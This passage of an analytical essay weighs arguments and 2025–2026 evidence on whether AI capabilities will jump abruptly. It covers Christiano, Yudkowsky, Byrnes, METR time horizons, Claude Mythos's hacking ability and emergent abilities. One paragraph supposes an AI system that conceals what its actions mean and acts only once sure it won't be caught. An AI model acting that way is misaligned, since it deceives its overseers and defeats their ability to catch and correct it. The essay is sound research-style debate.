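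Christiano said he would expect a jump if, for example, people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly became willing, or if investment grew from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Overall, he gave about a 30% chance that the economy would double in one year without first having doubled over four years, and a 10 to 20% chance that the world would be as abrupt as the one Yudkowsky imagines.

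*Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) introduced a collection of the arguments for a jump. AI Impacts' resulting review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, found none of them convincing but called the question open. It measures a jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare across all technologies, and AI Impacts had verified only around five.

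The review covers the "secret sauce" idea under the heading "one algorithm". If intelligence is simple, researchers might find it in very few, huge steps. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It would change its mind if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple and very simple innovations did tend to cause jumps.

The closest argument to the missing gear is that a new technology can "start high". Half a word processor is not a useful forerunner of a whole one, and the first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, with no smaller ones before it. AI Impacts answered that a feature like wingspan can start high because nobody cares much about it, whereas anything important serves some broader purpose, such as making a profit, that older technology already served to some degree. If AGI started high on something important, it should cause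 a jump in how well that broader purpose is served, and such jumps are rare. This is a good reason to start with a low probability of such a jump, but it relies on AGI resembling other technologies, which is part of what Yudkowsky disputes.

### Near misses that nobody builds or uses

Yudkowsky accepted that there will always be, in hindsight, a forerunner of the first AGI. He denied that a forerunner with most of the technology must have most of the impact. A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

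He also disputed Christiano's assumptions about incentives. A near miss might not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. Even if it worked well, regulation could keep it from earning much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. Without large profits from the near miss, people have less reason to build it first.

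Yudkowsky's examples don't all support the same claim. An aeroplane needs lift, control and a light engine, so it is a case of necessary parts, though gliders flew earlier without an engine. Bitcoin is closer to a threshold, because a digital currency had to get past the regulators to be useful. Yudkowsky says that a 10% better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal. Crossing a threshold like this could make an AI system's value jump, but not its ability.

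His comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is harder to answer, because in a chain reaction a smooth change in one quantity causes an abrupt change in another. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction that starts with a million fissions falls to about 45 per generation if k = 0.999, but grows to about 22 billion if k = 1.001. If each improvement that an AI system makes to itself leads to k further improvements, a tiny increase in k could likewise turn a process that dies out into one that explodes.

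The same model also predicts a warning before k reaches 1. Below that point, each original improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting itself, which is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. If k rises slowly, AI research should speed up enormously before the process becomes self-sustaining, as Christiano expects. If one insight takes k from 0.5 to 1.001, the only warning is that research was going twice as fast as it would have without the feedback. A critical point therefore makes the change sudden only if k passes quickly through the values just below 1. Yudkowsky thought an AI system that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that was great at it.

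An AI system's own incentives could create another threshold. If it could hide only 95% of what its actions meant, it would do nothing suspicious, because people might catch it. Once it was certain of hiding everything, it could act. Observers would see a sudden change in its behaviour, even if its ability to hide had grown smoothly.

AI Impacts gave a general reply to arguments from thresholds, using guns as an example. If guns fired bullets at 100 metres per second and would become a hundred times more useful just above 500, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to pass 500. The first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money would hardly jump.

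This reply has two weaknesses. First, it may assume that people can locate the threshold in advance, a question raised in *Missing gear for intelligence*. If nobody knew that 500 metres per second mattered, the first manufacturer to reach it would get a windfall. Second, the speed of guns in the example can jump even if their value for money doesn't. For AI safety, a jump in ability is dangerous even if somebody paid a fair price for it.

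AI Impacts also considered the argument that matching human ability is itself a threshold, because an AI system could replace people if it were slightly better than them but not if it were slightly worse. It found this argument weak because people differ widely in skill and machines overtake them at different times on different tasks.

### A new paradigm with little work left to do

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in detail that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that large language models lack it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a mostly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and has learned farming, science and rocketry without a change of design. He expects AGI to come from a new paradigm that works more like the brain, probably within 5 to 25 years.

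Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results of this new paradigm to superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He says that the scenario *AI 2027* puts a similar gap at millions of person-years. He thinks the transition would take at most two years and that a single training run might cover all of it. He also expects training to need a thousand times less computation than language models used in 2022. None of this requires the AI system to improve itself.

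Byrnes expects so little remaining work because a brain-like system, unlike a language model, would have to work out almost everything for itself. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, can't take them far beyond existing human knowledge. Any obstacle that kept a brain-like system from superintelligence would probably also have kept it from doing anything impressive, so most obstacles would be gone by the time it impressed people. It would also have to outdo language models before many people paid attention.

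That last point is a threshold, and it could hide gradual progress. Suppose existing systems improve by one point a month and a new kind of system improves by 20. The best available system then improves by one point a month until the new kind takes the lead, and by 20 a month afterward. The level of ability doesn't jump, but anyone who watched only the best system would see progress become 20 times as fast without warning. Christiano allowed for this in 2021, when he said a new competitor could bring giant gains if it was improving faster. He was betting that people would adopt the new approach while it was still slightly worse than the old one.

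Byrnes's readers raised several objections. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that an early version of the new paradigm would be weaker, and that developers would combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition. He also pointed out that modern language models took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain much of their core, so a short description doesn't imply that little work remains.

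Greenblatt also thought the need for computation could slow the new paradigm down. Its first versions might need a thousand times as much computation as the brain to match top human experts, and researchers would need time to close that gap. He expected that somebody would use a large computing cluster to train a system that could automate much of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. This is Christiano's argument about generality again, with the need for computation as the weakness of the early version.

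Byrnes doubted that combining a brain-like learner with language models would help. He considered the cortex the essential ingredient and thought AI researchers already knew about the brain's other useful components. He also thought the ability to imitate would hinder a brain-like learner, much as a reflex to repeat what other people say would hinder a person trying to understand them.

Byrnes argues that people might have missed a simple idea, just as they could have invented wheeled suitcases much earlier than they did. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. A problem can resist experts for a long time and still have a short solution. Byrnes expects language models to help in the search for the new paradigm only as research aids comparable to a search engine. It would hardly matter to him if they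 found it by themselves, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

His estimate of zero to 30 person-years is the weakest step in his argument. One commenter accepted that the brain's design is simple enough to fit in the genome, but noted that the genome could easily hold 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. A few of them might produce a very expensive AGI, or one with an unskilled worker's abilities, and finding the rest could still take a lot of work.

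### Apes and humans

Humans are the main example on Yudkowsky's side. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain technology but nowhere near 10% of human impact. Natural selection adds few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have opened up a huge range of abilities at once. Yudkowsky concludes that AI researchers could come across a similar change.

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to develop technology. Selection can improve one quality smoothly while a quality it isn't selecting for changes abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find the useful intermediate designs that evolution skipped. AI Impacts agreed, and inferred that one could probably build agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. It also questioned how much of human success comes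 from individual intelligence, since language lets groups accumulate knowledge.

Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said it explains why AI might develop differently, but not why the result would be smooth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had proposed that each side write down a curve for how much ability further investment in thinking produces, and state which curves are inconsistent with history. Neither side in the 2021 debate produced such a curve.

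Culture provides a partial one. If an animal copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) animals before one gets it wrong. That is 10 animals at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Small improvements in copying could therefore have caused a large gain in accumulated knowledge. As with the chain reaction, which follows the same formula, the gain is rapid near the end, but a breeder who selected for accumulated knowledge would notice the many intermediate stages.

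Richard Ngo, who also took part in the 2021 discussions, accepted much of Christiano's reply but doubted that people search so much better than evolution. Researchers once neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticizing them. Ngo added that if an insight works better with more computing power, a delay in finding it makes its eventual effect larger, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

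Rohin Shah defended Christiano's side. He imagined studying physics for years, then taking up abstract algebra and learning it unusually fast. Someone who tracked only his algebra would see a sudden jump, but it would be strange to blame the late start on an oversight in how he had studied algebra, because he had been trying to learn physics. Similarly, he argued, evolution had not been selecting for culture and failing to produce it. He would take Ngo's comparison more seriously if there were evidence that AI developers don't select for intelligence.

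Christiano and Shah have the better argument here, since companies test their systems for usefulness all the time. But selection for usefulness helps only if developers test the right kind of system. If nearly all of them work on language models, they may neglect a brain-like design as long as its early versions look useless.

The ape example is also weak evidence that intelligence depends on one missing part. Evolution is a local search with no finished design to work towards. Nearly every ancestor of modern humans had to function well enough to reproduce, so the brain can't have been useless until one last part was added. Yudkowsky made this point himself in 2008, writing that in evolution the cause "can't literally be a 'missing gear'". He suggested that the final changes might have given the brain more control over itself, or made individuals more curious.

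This argument doesn't rule out that AGI depends on one missing part. Each change had to help an animal survive, or at least do little harm, but one change could still account for most of the difference in technology. An ancestor could also have been good at surviving but unable to do science.

The example also doesn't show that intelligent designs are fragile. A local search can reach a fragile solution if a suitable path leads there, so we can't infer from the existence of a path whether the solution is fragile. There is some direct evidence that the human brain tolerates changes of the size evolution makes. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, and the vast majority of children still learn to speak and reason. Most of these mutations fall in stretches of DNA where they probably have little effect, so this evidence applies to typical mutations but not to changes in important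 genes.

*Missing gear for intelligence* quotes an argument by Wei Dai that the brain of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, must have been built much like a typical professor's. A few adjustments to an AI system might therefore bring a similar gain, and a small project could find them first. But then there would be even better designs close to good ones, which is nearly the opposite of fragility. People's abilities also span the whole range between an average professor's and von Neumann's, so intermediate designs exist.

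Evolution's path matters less if researchers copy a finished brain instead of searching for a new design. A commenter on Byrnes's argument noted that steam engines improved step by step from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may get nothing to work until the last piece is in. Engineers who follow a blueprint can add parts in an order that leaves every intermediate machine useless. A sudden jump in capability when the last part is added is therefore most plausible if AGI comes from reverse-engineering the brain, and less plausible if it comes from trial and error, where researchers mostly keep changes that already help.

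## Whether weaker versions came first

Christiano in 2018 and Shah in 2020 both expected people to build slightly weaker AI systems before very strong ones. The record up to December 2026 mostly supports them. The strongest language models came after models that were only somewhat weaker, and even a model that caused alarm over its hacking ability was only about seven months ahead of the trend. Individual abilities have developed less gradually. Some appear within a short stretch of training, and some copies of a model never learn them.

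### Successive models instead of one search

As far as anyone has disclosed, no leading AI company reached its best models through a single huge architecture search like the one Ofer imagined. The companies trained successive versions of the same basic design, the transformer, with more computing power and better training methods. Published automated architecture searches tested much smaller networks.

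*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months and a thousandfold increase about five years. The field as a whole therefore trained models at the intermediate sizes that Shah expected a lab to try first.

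Growth in computing power accounts for most of the improvement. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), computing power at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, computing power supplied about four-fifths of the combined gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put its share at 60 to 95% for 2012 to 2023. The newer estimate leaves out models that reason at length before they answer, so it misses an important part of recent progress.

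### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

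p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that it succeeded 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks, which makes b about 0.8. The curve then predicts a success rate of 66% on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore do some of the work of a model with an eight-hour horizon, as Christiano's argument would suggest.

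The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Progress used to be slower. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period it covers, and at about 165 days from 2023 onward on an older set of tasks.

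A trend line could still hide large steps between one model and the next. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a set of unusual machine learning problems and lists successive models, so the steps are easy to compare.

| Model | Release | Time horizon in hours | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.4 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
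| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 11.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 30.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 | 1.2 |

The horizon grew more than ninetyfold in 32 months, but no model had more than 3.3 times the horizon of the one before it. The largest increase came with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Even this new training method brought an increase that was modest compared with the total growth.

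Larger training runs did not bring a sudden leap either. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks by August 2025. By then, several companies had trained models on a much larger scale than GPT-4, and progress was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

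The biggest apparent step on METR's tasks came a few months later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, which reached about twelve hours two and a half months later. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true increase could have been tiny or more than tenfold.

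### What the trend can and can't measure

These horizons come from tidy tasks with clear success criteria. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap greatly affects estimates of how capable the models are, but has less bearing on whether weaker models came first.

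The other part of the prediction, that the earlier systems will be only slightly weaker, is harder to test. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. A small rise in score could reflect a large gain in real ability, and a large rise could reflect a small one. The time horizon has a natural unit, but a step from one hour to two need not be as large, in any useful sense, as a step from ten to twenty.

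Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the measure. The general capability score that Shah cited in June 2026 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a version of the WeirdML benchmark. Models are easier to train in those fields because computers can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

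By November 2026, AI was also speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In the chain-reaction model, where each improvement leads to k further ones, that speed-up corresponds to a k of about 0.4, well below the critical value of 1.

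Christiano predicted this order of events, with AI systems accelerating research before they can replace the researchers. But less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive of the forecasters' models. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. So a series of weaker systems can precede a strong one and still leave people little time to react.

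### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to see how unusual the model was. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

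A seven-month lead is very small compared with the jumps AI Impacts looked for, which were worth more than ten years of earlier progress. It can still mean a large difference in what a system can do, because the earlier progress was itself extremely fast. METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, so seven months of progress multiplies them by almost four.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a step up in cyber capabilities, which were already improving rapidly. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the gains were most significant in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of these, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Earlier models could complete some of the steps, even though the rise in the success rate from zero to 30% looks like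 a sudden new ability.

Mythos Preview had a slightly weaker forerunner, an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through development) that was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. Some outside testers evaluated this checkpoint, so it did not stay within one project like the near misses in Ofer's scenario. But several people wrongly concluded from it that the final model was no better than GPT-5.5.

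The jump was also limited to part of what an attacker needs. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on looking for flaws, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so better exploitation may have been what made complete attacks possible.

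In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the model fits the trend given its greater size and the time elapsed. He thinks the real break from the trend was that Anthropic could again train larger models. Christiano had made a similar exception for a surge in investment.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were found only in larger language models. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Training loss fell smoothly over the same range, so it was hard to predict when the next ability would appear.

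Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time scores 0.6%. At 80% it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The model's skill improves steadily, but its score barely moves at first and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, most of the sudden rise disappeared.

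That explanation doesn't cover every case. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next token, which can rise by any amount. When the model had to continue a repeated sequence, this probability stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two saved checkpoints.

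One study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten copies of each size. The copies differed in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Some of the smaller copies never learned the repetition task, while others of the same size did. All ten copies learned it at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between copies.

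The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterward, one attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the task required both. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance.

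The earlier checkpoint therefore already had nearly everything the task required. This small example of Yudkowsky's missing gear arose in ordinary training, but the ability is narrow, and the two checkpoints were only part of one training run.

A second experiment used sparse parities, the problem on which gradient descent makes hidden progress. A one-layer transformer was trained to predict 16 digits, each of which depended on the parity of three of the 16 digits before it. The total loss fell in a series of sudden drops, each occurring when the model learned which three inputs determined one of the outputs. The order in which it learned the outputs differed between random seeds. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention heads toward the right inputs, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

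*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looks for the same kind of split in larger models. Training many of them from scratch would cost too much, so its experiments used pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with the upper layer reset before further training. The paper argues that near the size at which an ability emerges, scores fall into separate clusters, with some seeds succeeding and others failing. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, part of what the model has to learn is just the required answer format.

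A smooth average can hide such a split. If three of ten copies score 100% and seven score zero, the average is 30%, though no copy scores near that. Conversely, a company that trains one model of each size may see an abrupt jump even though the chance of success rises gradually with size.

This gives some support to Ofer's suggestion that a search might succeed because of a different random start. If a forerunner has a one in two chance of learning an ability, half the time there will be no warning. But the effect should be much weaker for general capability, because luck in learning many separate abilities partly averages out.

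### A few large innovations

Algorithmic progress is also less even than the overall trend. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Removing most of them raised the requirement by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. One set of changes should have improved efficiency by a factor of 21.7 if their separate gains multiplied, but together they improved it by only 7.9.

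Two innovations had much larger effects, but mainly in large training runs. One was the transformer, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing power between more weights and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 computing budgets. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The estimate relies heavily on extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights.

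The transformer's arrival in 2017 brought no sudden leap to AGI, although such concentration resembles the "secret sauce" that would cause a jump. Most of the computing power was still missing then. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with the computing budget, from about 77 times at 2017 levels to 352 times or more at 2023 levels. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a lower range of 3 to 46 times. If computing power grows 4.1 times a year, that range equals between nine months and almost three years of growth, well below AI Impacts' ten-year mark.

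The same numbers support Ngo's point about late discoveries. If researchers had discovered the transformer six years later, they would have gained a factor of 352 or more all at once, several times the gain in 2017.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for why the large gains depend on scale. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because budgets were growing. If computing power stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself with a fixed amount, the search might shift toward methods that get more out of small runs.

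Private methods already create large differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same level of ability. Computing power usually takes almost three years to grow that much. The leader's advantage over its closest competitor may be far smaller.

### Fragility and other paths to AGI

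The existence of earlier models that were almost as capable doesn't show that the designs are robust. Successive models are separate networks, often with different sizes and newly trained weights, so a small gap in ability between them is not evidence of how either would respond to a small change in its own weights. Llama-7B, for example, is part of this gradual improvement even though it depends on a single super weight.

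The record also covers very few changes of basic method. The move to transformers and the introduction of long reasoning both brought noticeable gains without a leap to AGI, but two examples are too few to say how large the next change could be. Both also built on methods most researchers were already using. The trend in language models would not show how close the kind of brain-like system Byrnes expects might be.
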